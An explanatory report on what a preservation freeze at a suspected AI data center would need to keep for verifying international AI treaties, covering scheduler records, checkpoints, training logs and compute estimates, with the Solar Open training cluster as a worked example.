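# What a preservation freeze would have to capture at an AI data center

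## What a preservation freeze is and what a training run leaves behind

A preservation freeze is a duty on the operator of a suspected AI data center to keep the evidence of what its chips have been doing, starting when someone requests an inspection. It is meant to help verify international agreements on AI, under which one country would need to check that another is keeping to a limit on the AI systems it builds. No such treaty exists, but there are drafts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one out article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the race toward AI more capable than humans. The draft limits training runs, the long computations, spread over many chips, that produce or change a model. The size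 of a run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers it performs. The draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

An inspector can learn what a data center could have done by counting its chips, but learning what it did last week or last spring requires records such as lists of jobs, saved copies of models, and readings of power and network traffic. Nearly all of these are computer files, and the people with the most reason to delete them also have the access to do so.

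### The hours before the inspectors arrive

Many arms control inspections follow a timetable, but a challenge inspection begins when one country names a site it suspects, and inspectors go there at short notice. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, in the Federation of American Scientists copy, the inspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival at the point of entry. The annex also has separate provisions for "Securing the site, exit monitoring", as listed in *cwc treaty verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Scher and colleagues borrow this mechanism and give the host country 24 hours to grant access from when the treaty's Executive Council calls for the inspection. During those hours, officials may watch the site and search any person or vehicle that leaves it.

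Watching the exits can help stop people from removing drums of chemicals or racks of servers, but it can't stop anyone with the right password from deleting data, whether they are inside the building or on another continent.

In practice, the warning may be much longer than 24 hours. In the draft, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so if the suspected site is in either country, that country takes part in the decision to inspect it. (A sister version, *Article X* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, requires only a majority.) A country may also first raise its concern with the other side, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. An operator with something to hide could use that time to delete evidence.

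A freeze that begins when the council votes comes too late if the host has known for days. Starting it at the first formal request closes most of the gap, but that request also alerts the host, and a determined cheat may delete the files anyway. The freeze still makes the deletion stronger evidence, because the operator has to explain why a log that existed on the day of the request is missing the day after. The operator could otherwise answer, perhaps truthfully, that the system deletes old logs on a timer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a treaty could define non-cooperation as a violation in its own right, or presume that it indicates a more serious one.

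### How a training run works

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts these numbers. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents one case in unusual detail. GPUs are the processors that do most AI work, and the report covers a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs that trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, between August and December 2025. The cluster had 63 servers, or nodes, of eight GPUs each, with 60 used for training and three kept as spares. Five organizations ran it together: SK Telecom handled cloud operations, Upstage developed the model, Lablup provided the cluster management software, NVIDIA provided the hardware, and VAST Data provided the storage. The project was openly documented and was not suspected of any wrongdoing.

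Training proceeds in iterations. In the main phase of the Solar Open run, each GPU took 28 stretches of text per iteration, so the 480 training GPUs together took 13,440. Each stretch was about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) long, for a total of more than 50 million tokens per iteration. The cluster held six copies of the model, each spread over ten nodes. In each iteration, the GPUs run the text through the model, measure how badly it predicts the text, and calculate which way to adjust each weight. The nodes then exchange these corrections, called gradients, over a fast internal network and combine them so that every copy changes in the same way.

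The nodes have to advance together, so one slow node delays all the others. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to nodes, must provide all 60 at once or none, because the job cannot start on a partial set. Hundreds of chips therefore run at full capacity on a single job for days and pause at the same time, which is probably the most useful fact about training for an investigator.

Training pauses mostly to save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of a model in training, including its weights and the running statistics that the training program needs to resume where it stopped. During the main phase, the cluster wrote one about every 2 hours 13 minutes. Checkpoints are necessary because hardware breaks. Lablup recorded 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56 hours. Each time, the run lost the work done since the last checkpoint, which was about an hour on average.

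One training run therefore appears in the records as a series of separate jobs. Lablup counted 224 multi-node sessions in 73 days. Many failed before any training began, and the longest ran for just over nine days. An operator who wanted to hide a large run could show inspectors an accurate list of short jobs.

Unlike training, inference (running a finished model to answer requests) leaves the weights fixed, so no gradients travel between nodes. Each request is separate, and a copy of the model needs only enough chips to hold it. At two bytes per weight, a 102-billion-parameter model takes up 204 GB, which fits in the memory of two B200s with some room left for processing requests. A company with many users runs many copies, but the copies don't need to be synchronized.

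Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. Chips would be placed in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slower links to everything outside it. The outside links would be fast enough for the text that inference produces but too slow for gradients. They are less hopeful about distinguishing training from inference by outside measurements such as power use, at least where a government is trying to disguise one as the other. The two are also hard to separate in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the weights change according to the scores. Much of this computing is inference, but the draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training.

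### What the evidence has to settle

Inspectors at a suspected site need answers to six questions, and a freeze is only as good as the answers it keeps available.

1. Was there a training run? Busy chips alone do not settle this, since a popular model can keep a data center busy with inference.
2. How large was it? Under the draft treaty the total FLOP decides whether a run is legal. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, an earlier NVIDIA chip, would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, on realistic but optimistic assumptions about how hard they work. By the same arithmetic 480 of them, as many chips as trained Solar Open, would need about 24 days, and B200s are faster.
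3. When did it happen? The draft sets a lower ceiling, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of any model that existed before the treaty. The dates decide which ceiling applies.
4. On which chips? A run might extend over several sites, none of them large enough to attract attention. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately plan for the pessimistic case in which such scattered training loses little efficiency.
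5. What model came out? The size of a run is a rough guide to what the model can do. To test it, inspectors need the weights.
6. Where is the model now? Those 204 GB fit on one ordinary drive. If a copy has left the building, switching off every chip inside does not bring it back.

No single kind of record covers all six. For example, a job list may show when a run took place and which chips it used, but not where the weights went.

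### Four duties under one word

"Freeze" can mean at least four things, and an operator could fulfil one of them while breaking another.

| Duty | What the operator must do | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stop deleting or overwriting records that already exist | Keeps the past as it stood at the request |
| Copy | Duplicate those records and put the duplicate where the operator alone cannot alter it | Guards against later loss or tampering |
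| Added recording | Start logging something, or log it more finely | Covers the time from the request onward |
| Halt | Stop running jobs, or start no new ones | Preserves nothing by itself, but keeps a run from going further |

Because storage is finite, training programs commonly keep only the latest few checkpoints and delete the oldest each time they write another. A job that continues to do this after a preservation request breaches the hold, even if no one intervenes, because it destroys records that existed when the request was made. At the example cluster's pace, a job that kept its last three checkpoints would replace them all within seven hours, long before inspectors with a 24-hour deadline arrived. The operator can comply without stopping the job, either by switching off automatic deletion or by moving each old checkpoint elsewhere before it is deleted. The Solar Open cluster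 had room to keep its old checkpoints. Its storage filled by about 510 TB in 55 days, mainly with checkpoints, and was still more than half empty at the end.

The weights in GPU memory are a harder case because they are newer than any checkpoint and every iteration overwrites them. Complying with a hold that covered them would require stopping training, so it seems better to confine the hold to stored records. Inspectors who want the weights as they were at the time of the request can demand a fresh checkpoint, which is a form of added recording.

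Halting a training run can destroy evidence. If the operator just kills the job, everything the chips have computed since the last checkpoint is lost, which on this cluster can be up to 2 hours 13 minutes of work. An order to halt should therefore require the operator to save a checkpoint first.

The weaker kind of halt, "start no new jobs", can also stop work that is already running. If failures strike at random, at the cluster's rate of one every 56 hours, a running job has about a one in three chance of crashing within the first day. Lablup's software can restart a failed job automatically, typically after 11 minutes. If a restart counts as a new job, a crash turns the weaker halt into the full one, but if restarts are allowed, the operator has a reason to describe every job as a restart.

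Taken literally, a preservation duty on the operator does not cover records held by a customer or supplier, since the operator cannot preserve files it does not control. On the Solar Open cluster, the obvious company to place under the duty would be SK Telecom, which ran the cloud service, but Upstage developed the model and VAST Data supplied the storage. In the cluster's early days, starting a training job took more than eight hours instead of minutes, and the partners found the cause only after comparing application, scheduler, network and storage records on one timeline. Inspectors with the records of only one custodian (whoever actually holds a record) might well be unable to explain a similar problem.

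A treaty can solve part of this problem by putting the duty on the state. Scher and colleagues word their training ban this way, requiring each country not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to exceed the limits. A hold worded the same way would bind the operator, the customer, the supplier and the electricity utility if all of them are in that country. If the customer is abroad, a second government has to act within the same few hours.

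### What the published proposals ask for

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) name the evidence most directly in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Inspectors of a data center would examine records and transcripts of large training runs, and activity logs from the chips themselves, to check that the chips ran only licensed code and stayed within agreed limits. Examining the chip logs would probably require new rules for chip hardware. The proposal includes challenge inspections at short notice and lists "doctoring logs" among the ways to evade them, but it contains no rule about keeping the logs once an inspection is pending.

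The longer technical reports are mostly about records that accumulate continuously. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data center keep a registry of its chip activity. A verifier could test the registry, partly by re-running some of the declared work, and the operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. MIRI's *Summary* of that report reduces the first step to requiring data centers to log chip activity for later auditing. One scheme from Harack and colleagues relies on special verification hardware inside data centers and on a separate, mutually verified data center that can process the results without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, from security features in the chips to staff interviews, meant to confirm that the operator has declared all its chip uses and described them accurately.

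Some of the checks that Baker and colleagues describe depend on stored training data or user prompts, which may include medical files or state secrets. One option they offer is to store such data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially where no discrepancy turns up. This protects privacy, but the data may be gone by the time someone becomes suspicious. A freeze would work well with this option, because data could be stored briefly by default and deletion could stop once somebody asks for an inspection. They roughly estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing it with a large model, so cost is hardly an obstacle. For extreme cases they also describe a "precautionary pause", in which the verifier demands that some or all of the clusters switch off during the investigation, which is a halt rather than a preservation freeze.

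*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They recommend continuous monitoring of indicators such as power-grid data and chip exports, with on-site inspection as the backstop. Their most interesting addition is that an anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any country having to make an accusation. Such inspections otherwise tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful ally. The same anomaly could trigger a freeze, though they do not suggest one.

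The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no explicit duty to preserve records from the moment of an inspection request in its articles on training, chips, verification or inspections, and neither the proposal by Wasil and colleagues nor the Uppsala one supplies that rule. The Scher draft does have parts of the other three duties. For a declared run under monitoring, the country must hand over checkpoints on request, which is a limited duty to copy. Verification at declared sites may include measurements of power, heat and network traffic, which is a kind of added recording. A country that discovers a run above the limits must halt it, and must power off any chips whose use the treaty body cannot verify.

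The closest provision to a hold forbids destroying AI chips, even broken ones, without oversight, but no similar rule protects the files that record what those chips computed. One clause would also hinder copying, because inspectors who approve a monitored training run may not remove data or storage devices from the site.

The omission probably arises because these schemes are designed mainly around declared data centers that are monitored from the start, where a second set of records already exists outside the operator's control. A challenge inspection may well lead to a site that nobody declared or where the monitoring failed, and there the operator's own files may be all that inspectors have.

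## Job scheduler records

Users submit each job to the scheduler with a request, such as 60 nodes for seven days. The scheduler holds the job in a queue, starts it when enough nodes are free, and records what happened. Operators use these records to bill customers, share the machines fairly and find out why jobs fail. Inspectors could use the same records to reconstruct months of activity. The files are tiny compared with checkpoints.

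### Why a large run stands out

Before a large training run can start, its nodes have to open communication channels with one another, and Lablup notes that a job with only some of its nodes gets stuck at this step. Suppose two 60-node jobs are waiting for a 63-node cluster and the scheduler hands out nodes one at a time. Each job might end up holding about 30 nodes, and both would wait forever while the GPUs sat idle. Gang scheduling avoids this by giving a job all the nodes it asked for or none.

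This leaves a recognizable entry in which 60 nodes start on one job at the same moment and stop together hours or days later. An inference service usually looks different, because its copies start and stop separately as demand changes. Similarly, in the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, *Gang Scheduling* gives AI training as an example of work that needs an all-or-nothing policy and AI inference as an example of work that can use a looser one.

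But the policy is only a clue. In *Workload-Aware Scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36*, helayoty notes that some inference also needs several machines to start together. A large weather simulation would also leave much the same entry as a training run.

### What a job record contains

Slurm is a scheduler common on research and AI clusters, and the company SchedMD develops it. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that prints job records, lists more than a hundred fields. The most useful ones for an inspection are these:

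| Slurm field | What it holds | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| User, Account | Who submitted the job, and the account it ran under | Whom to question |
| NodeList, NNodes | Names and number of the nodes | On which chips? How large? |
| AllocTRES | Resources given to the job, including GPUs if the site counts them | How large? |
| Submit, Start, End | Dates and times | When? How large? |
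| State, ExitCode, FailedNode | How the job ended, and any node whose failure killed it | Did a later job continue it? |
| SubmitLine, WorkDir, StdOut | The full command, the working directory and the naming pattern of the output file | Was it training? Where are its checkpoints and logs? |
| JobName, Comment | Free text | What the user called it |
| Batch script, environment | The submitted script and its settings, if the site stores them | Was it training? Which model? |

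None of these fields shows where the finished model is now.

Job records may not even include the GPU count. Slurm always tracks nodes, but it tracks GPUs only if the administrator adds them to a list, according to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*. If a job had whole nodes to itself, inspectors can work out the GPU count by multiplying the number of nodes by the GPUs in each.

The job script is probably the most valuable item, since it typically names the training program, the settings file and the checkpoint from which to resume. It is also the item a site is most likely to lack. Nielsen (2025) explained why to SchedMD in *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, writing on behalf of a physics cluster at the Technical University of Denmark. The cluster keeps its job records forever, which is also Slurm's default according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*.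 It planned to leave script storage off because scripts take up far more room and Slurm could not then delete them without deleting the job records too. SchedMD has since added a separate time limit for scripts, which may lead more sites to store them. If a site does not store scripts, a freeze can require the operator to start, but that only captures scripts for jobs submitted afterwards.

### The same evidence in Kubernetes

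Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which also hold the files those programs need. It groups the containers into pods. A 60-node training job would usually appear as 60 or more pods. Kubernetes has no single record equivalent to a Slurm entry, so inspectors have to assemble one from several records.

Pod events are short notices of changes, such as the scheduler assigning a pod to a node or a container failing. They help establish when a job ran and on which chips. Container logs hold whatever the program printed. A training program usually prints its iteration number and its error on the training text, and these entries are strong evidence of training. But Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture* warns that these logs disappear when the system evicts a pod from its node, and that Kubernetes has no long-term log storage of its own.

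The audit log records who asked the cluster's control software for what, when, and from which address. At its more detailed settings, it also includes the full text of a request, which for a new job would normally give the software to run and the number of GPUs. But according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the software logs nothing unless the administrator supplies a policy file, and the policy can exclude particular users or kinds of request. An empty audit log may therefore have an innocent explanation. To know what the log should contain, inspectors also need the policy file and the date it was last changed.

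Clusters also implement gang scheduling in different ways. Kubernetes (2026) announced in September that its built-in version had reached beta, but administrators still have to switch it on. Before that, clusters relied on add-ons such as Volcano and Kueue, each with its own format. The Solar Open cluster used Lablup's Sokovan scheduler. A freeze should therefore specify the information to preserve rather than the fields of one product.

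### Joining many jobs into one run

Inspectors who want to know the size of a run first have to identify the jobs that made it up. On the Solar Open cluster, 60-node jobs occupied about 96.6% of the 73 days in the scheduler's log, and each of the five longest ran for more than 3.6 days. But only about two dozen of the 224 sessions did any substantial training. One job trained for 25.4 hours, then failed 30 times in a row as the software kept restarting it.

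Lablup linked automatic restarts by grouping consecutive sessions with the same task name. This produced 12 chains containing 73 attempts, about a third of all sessions. Most of the other sessions were manual starts, which inspectors would have to link using other evidence: the same user and account, the same working directory, the same number of nodes, and a short gap between one job's end and the next one's start. Matching node lists can help at a large site, but they are little help on this 63-node cluster, where any two 60-node jobs share at least 57 nodes.

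If Slurm puts a failed job back in the queue, the job keeps its number, and a counter records the restart. But by default, the command that prints the records shows only the latest attempt, so a run that restarted ten times could look like one short job. It also covers only the current day, and ordinary users see only their own jobs. Inspectors should ask for the records of all users and dates, including duplicates, or preferably a copy of the whole database. If someone resubmits a job by hand, it gets a new number, and nothing in Slurm links it to the old one.

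A checkpoint is the strongest evidence that two jobs belong to the same run. If one job loads a checkpoint that another saved, it continues that run, whatever the jobs are called. This affects the computing total as well as the timeline. The Solar Open sessions, for example, are labeled v2 to v5. If v3 started from v2's weights, the computing for both counts toward one model, but if v3 started from scratch, each version has its own total. The job records aren't enough to tell which happened.

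### Estimating the size of a run

Once the jobs are joined, inspectors can estimate how much computing went into the run:

FLOP = chips × peak rate per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization here is the share of the chip's advertised peak that the training program achieves. Lablup counts 1,294 hours of training, which on 480 GPUs is about 621,000 GPU-hours, or 2.24 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds. NVIDIA rates the B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With an assumed utilization of 40%, the formula gives 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

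There is a second way to calculate the total, from the model instead of the chips:

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to run a token through the model, and about four more to work out the corrections. Only active parameters count because Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 12 billion active parameters out of 102 billion, and 19.7 trillion tokens of pre-training. These figures give a total of 1.42 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a further stage with 1.15 trillion tokens raises to 1.50 × 10²⁴. Using all 102 billion parameters by mistake would make the total more than eight times too large.

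The first estimate is therefore about a third too high, which seems respectable, but it hides two larger errors that partly cancel out.

One is the utilization. The *Solar Open Technical Report* gives a final speed of 7,200 tokens per second. This is evidently the speed of each GPU, since 500 iterations would then take about 133 minutes, almost exactly the interval between checkpoints. At that speed, each GPU performs 5.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, only 23% of its peak.

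The other is the number of hours. The 1,294 hours come from experiment-tracking software and seem to fall within the 55 days for which Lablup had detailed measurements. Even at full speed, the cluster could have processed only about 16 trillion tokens in that time, but the two stages total nearly 21 trillion. The scheduler's log covers 73 days, and 96.6% of that is about 1,690 hours, or 812,000 GPU-hours. At 23% utilization, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within about 1% of the figure from the tokens. The agreement is partly luck, because those hours include restarts and lost work, and the software got faster over time. An inspector who had the right hours but still assumed 40% utilization would have overestimated the total by 75%.

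It is easy to use the wrong utilization figure. Monitoring software reported "GPU utilization" above 99% during stable training on this cluster, but that figure measures how much of the time a GPU is busy, not how much arithmetic it does. Using 99% in the formula would overstate the run's computation more than fourfold. The number format also affects the estimate, because the B200's peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. Solar Open used a mixture, and a job record may not mention either format. A log of tokens per second would remove most of the guesswork, and Lablup recommends keeping one, which requires only a simple change to the training program's settings. Energy use provides a rougher check.

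The estimate can still be useful without a good figure for utilization. If the chips could not have reached a treaty's limit even at 100% of their peak for the format in use, the operator stayed within it. Here, 812,000 GPU-hours would pass the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft at only 15% of the 16-bit peak. An operator who claimed to have stayed below the limit would have to explain why utilization was lower than that. Judging by its token count, Solar Open would have exceeded the limit by half. At its final speed, the cluster needed about 46 days to reach 10²⁴, roughly twice as long as 480 of the older H100s would take on the draft's optimistic assumptions.

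### Where the records mislead

Job names are free text, so an operator can call a training job "climate model" or give each restart a new name. In Slurm, users or administrators can also edit comments and one of the exit codes after a job has finished. Node lists and times are better evidence than names, particularly if they match records that someone else holds.

An entry also shows who had the nodes but not what the nodes did. When operators of the Solar Open cluster suspected that a node was slow, they gave it a single-node job to keep it out of the main run. A node that appears busy in a job list could therefore be one that the operators had set aside.

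Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize than ordinary training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* describes SnapPO, a method that runs generation, scoring and training as independent processes and saves the intermediate results between them. In a job list, the generation process would look like inference, and it needs no gang scheduling because extra nodes can join without synchronizing with the rest. The second formula no longer works either, since generating a token takes about two operations per active weight instead of six. If a treaty counts all of this as training, as the MIRI draft does, inspectors have to find the generation jobs and include them in the count. Shared directories or a repeating sequence of generation, scoring and training could link the jobs.

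### What a cloud provider can add

Many AI developers rent their chips, and the company that owns the data center may see only the rental. If a customer rents 63 nodes for 73 days and runs its own scheduler on them, the provider's record might show one customer, one block of machines and 883,000 GPU-hours, but no jobs. The record is still useful because the customer can't delete it. It sets an upper limit on the size of any run, and inspectors can compare it with the customer's job list. On the Solar Open cluster, the 60-node jobs would account for 92% of those GPU-hours. If a customer's list accounted for only half, inspectors would want to know how the rest were used.

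In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to use such records systematically. Providers would verify their customers' identities and keep high-level records of how much computing each one uses. The paper argues that billing information and basic technical data, most of which providers already have, would probably be enough to develop ways to distinguish large-scale training from inference and measure the computing used. It acknowledges that making these methods robust against deliberate evasion is an open problem. Learning details such as the training data would still require access to the customer's code and files. The proposed duties would also apply when an AI company uses its own data centers, so that it can't avoid them by describing the work as internal. But the provider would then also be the suspect, so its records would not be an independent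 check.

Heim and colleagues' main example was Executive Order 14110, under which the US government was to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. They wanted to extend this to domestic customers using computing on the same scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rules for cloud providers. A freeze that relies on providers' records may therefore capture only what each company chose to collect for billing and maintenance, unless the treaty requires more.

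## Model checkpoints and training logs

Checkpoints contain what the nodes produced, which job records omit even when they show that 60 nodes spent nine days on one task. An outsider can also use a series of checkpoints to repeat a small part of the training and check whether the result is the same, so the series is much harder to fake than a list of jobs.

### What a full checkpoint holds

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists what a full checkpoint contains in the system ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses on its own AI clusters. From the GPUs, the system saves the weights and the state of the optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to calculate how far to move the weight. Adam also updates a more precise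 copy of the weights, because at 16 bits rounding would erase many small changes.

The system saves four items from each server's ordinary memory: the step number (the number of iterations completed), the schedule for how much each step changes the model, the state of the random-number generator, and the position in the data. The program collects texts of different lengths in a buffer until they fill the model's input, so a checkpoint also has to include the half-full buffer. Otherwise the restarted run would train on slightly different batches.

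Most of the size comes from the optimizer. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 4 bytes each for the precise copy and the two averages, or 12 bytes per parameter. The 16-bit working copy adds 2 more, but a checkpoint can omit it because it is only a rounded version of the precise copy. At 12 bytes each, 102 billion parameters would take 1,224 GB. Lablup calculated 1,295 GB for the Solar Open cluster, 6% more, by multiplying an average of 20.55 GB per node by all 63 nodes. If that average covers only the 60 nodes that trained, the total is 1,233 GB, within 1% of the prediction.

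The number of bytes a checkpoint stores per parameter depends on the optimizer. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, which keeps one running average instead of two for most weights. That lowers the checkpoint size from 12 bytes per parameter to about 8, so an inspector who assumed 12 would underestimate the number of parameters by about a third.

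A weights-only copy of Solar Open takes 204 GB, a sixth of the size of a full checkpoint. It is enough to run and test the model, but not to continue its training exactly. Inclusion AI's *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Chinese Ling 2.0 models, describes a comparison between types of GPU in which the model's error rose during the first 1,000 steps, partly because the engineers had not loaded the optimizer state. Inference does not use optimizer state, so finding it at a site whose operator claims only to serve users suggests that someone trained a model there, or at least brought one in to train further.

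Inspectors can also estimate the size of a run by multiplying the step number by the tokens processed per step, provided they know the batch size throughout. Solar Open's training processed about 55 million tokens per step, so the counter should read about 358,000 after 19.7 trillion tokens. StepFun raised its batch size from 4,096 to 16,384 texts over the first 400 billion tokens, so multiplying its step count by the final batch size would give too high a total. An operator may also have reset the counter between phases, which would make the total too low.

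Large training runs can produce hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint because every GPU saves its own share, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2026). On the Solar Open cluster, 48 nodes wrote about 26 GB each and the other 12 wrote about 2 GB each. ByteDance's system also writes an index that describes where every piece belongs. If an operator preserved everything except the index or one node's share, inspectors might be unable to load the model, even with most of the data intact. A freeze should therefore cover the whole checkpoint directory.

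### How often a run saves them

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work when something breaks. Suppose each save takes a time δ, failures come on average every M hours, and the run saves once every T. Saving then costs a share δ/T of the total time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs another T/2M. The sum is smallest when

T = √(2 × δ × M)

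For the main phase of Solar Open, Lablup estimates a save time of 18 seconds and a failure every 56.2 hours, which gives an optimum of about 45 minutes. The cluster actually saved about a third as often. This cost it 2.2% of its time instead of about 1.3%, which is probably why nobody hurried to change it. The later phases used longer texts and different intervals:

| Length of each text | Checkpoints detected | Save time | Optimum by the formula | Actual interval |
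|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 466 | 18 s | 44.9 min | 133.5 min |
| 32,000 tokens | 36 | 31.7 s | 59.7 min | 199 min |
| 100,000 tokens | 21 | 30 s | 58.1 min | 81.5 min |

Inclusion AI saved its trillion-parameter model, Ling-1T, every 48 minutes. It used the same formula, but expressed in failures per day instead of hours between failures. With Ling-1T's save time of 30 seconds, a 48-minute interval implies a failure about every 38 hours. Before engineers improved the software, each save took 269 seconds, and the best interval would have been almost two and a half hours. Faster saving therefore tends to leave inspectors with checkpoints that are closer together in time.

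Lablup identified the 523 checkpoints in the table from bursts of writing to storage, without looking inside the training program. Inspectors could count checkpoints the same way and compare the total with the files they find. At about 1.2 to 1.3 TB each, 523 checkpoints would fill some 650 to 680 TB, but the cluster's storage grew by only 510 TB. The operators evidently deleted something, most likely old checkpoints. Such deletion is routine, but under a freeze they would have to say what they deleted and when.

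### Where the copies are

On its way to permanent storage, a checkpoint can pass through several places, and most of them never hold a complete copy.

| Place | What it holds | Is it complete? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | The current weights and optimizer state, spread over all the GPUs | Only together with the step number and data position in host memory. The next iteration overwrites it. |
| Host memory (the server's ordinary memory) | Each node's share, waiting to go to storage | Only if every node's share is from the same step. A power cut erases it. |
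| Local disk | One node's share, or all of a small test job | For a large run, only together with the other nodes' disks |
| Shared storage | Every node's share and any index | Yes, once the save has finished |

The Solar Open nodes reserved part of their host memory for these copies when training began and reused it for every save. Inspectors would find at most one recent checkpoint there, and only if nobody had restarted the machines. Wan and colleagues report that saving to shared storage took an average of 200 seconds for an earlier 175-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs. If the request arrives during a save, the operator should keep both the last finished checkpoint and the one in progress.

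Newer designs make "the latest checkpoint" ambiguous. *TierCheck*, a prototype by Han and colleagues, saves small "differential" checkpoints very often, in the memory of the node itself and of a neighbor. These hold only the compressed changes since the previous save. The system sends full checkpoints to remote storage much less often, and clears the copies in memory once a full one is safe. Its developers tested it on 16 GPUs with models of up to 40 billion parameters. An operator with such a system could truthfully produce a latest checkpoint that is useless without the full one it builds on, so the hold should name the latest *full* checkpoint and any differential checkpoints saved after it.

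Other copies may exist outside the training cluster. Over six months, ByteDance had to rearrange checkpoints for different sets of GPUs 19,844 times for evaluation, 13,080 times for a later stage of training, and only 1,870 times to resume the original training. Under the company's older method, a separate job made each rearranged version and uploaded it to storage as a new copy. If the operator has deleted a checkpoint from the training directory, the evaluation team may still have a copy.

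### The records that go with a checkpoint

A checkpoint captures a single moment, so inspectors need the developers' logs to learn what happened between checkpoints. The most familiar log is the loss curve, which plots the model's error on its training text against the step number. Developers usually watch it in an experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases, which Solar Open's developers used. If they use a hosted tracker, the company that runs it also has a copy and becomes another custodian.

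Trackers receive only part of what a run measures. In StepFun's run, 4,096 GPUs sent nearly 6 million messages per iteration to a separate server, which combined them at the end of each iteration and stored the result. StepFun's published loss curve has a point for every step and marks where the batch size went up. An operator could invent such a curve, but inspectors can check it without retraining by running a stored checkpoint on the text declared for that step and seeing whether the loss matches the log.

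Configuration files record the run's settings, such as the batch size, number format and random seeds. Inspectors also need the version of the source code that each job used. Training can last for months, and Inclusion AI says its engineers keep changing the training software throughout. Solar Open's training used a development build of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, dated August 30, 2025. Such builds may not stay available for download, so the operator should keep the whole software image.

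A freeze would also have to capture the order of the training data, because the same texts in a different order produce different weights. Inclusion AI manages its data processing as code under version control, which should make the steps reproducible. Repeating them still requires the original texts, which an operator may delete once the training run has used them.

Evaluation results show what the model could do at each stage. ByteDance and Inclusion AI test checkpoints automatically while training continues. An inspector can repeat a logged test on the stored checkpoint, and if the scores differ, either the log or the file is wrong.

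Reinforcement learning adds another kind of record, because the model trains on its own outputs. Inspectors cannot simply generate these outputs again. StepFun explains that the software that generates outputs and the software that trains on them behave slightly differently, and that these differences build up over long answers. Its method discards outputs that have drifted too far from what the training software would produce. Repeating part of this training therefore requires the saved outputs, their rewards, and a record of which outputs the filter kept.

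The same project shows how a run can branch. StepFun trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then used their outputs to train a single model that started from an earlier checkpoint. The final model's series of checkpoints does not include the experts' training, so inspectors who followed only that series would miss it.

### Repeating part of the run

The idea of checking a treaty this way goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, in a form the operator could not alter. For each model, the operator would store a "training transcript" of the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would then check that retraining from the transcript produces the weights in the snapshots. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lack the security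 features for such snapshots, so inspectors at a suspected site may have to rely on the operator's own checkpoints, with no snapshots to compare them against.

Shavit adapted an earlier technique called proof-of-learning, which lets developers show that they trained a model themselves. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes what such a proof contains: for each checkpoint, the weights, a list of the data items that led to it, and supporting information such as the optimizer state. With these records, an inspection could go as follows:

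1. The operator hands over the complete list of checkpoints, and the inspectors pick a neighboring pair at random.
2. They load the earlier checkpoint, including its optimizer state and random seeds, on similar chips with the same code.
3. They train on the declared data, in the declared order, up to the step number of the later checkpoint.
4. They compare the weights they get with the stored ones.
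5. They repeat this for other pairs.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give a formula for the comparison. If W₁ and W₂ are the stored checkpoints and Ŵ is the result of the re-run, then

error = distance(Ŵ, W₂) ÷ average of distance(Ŵ, W₁) and distance(W₂, W₁)

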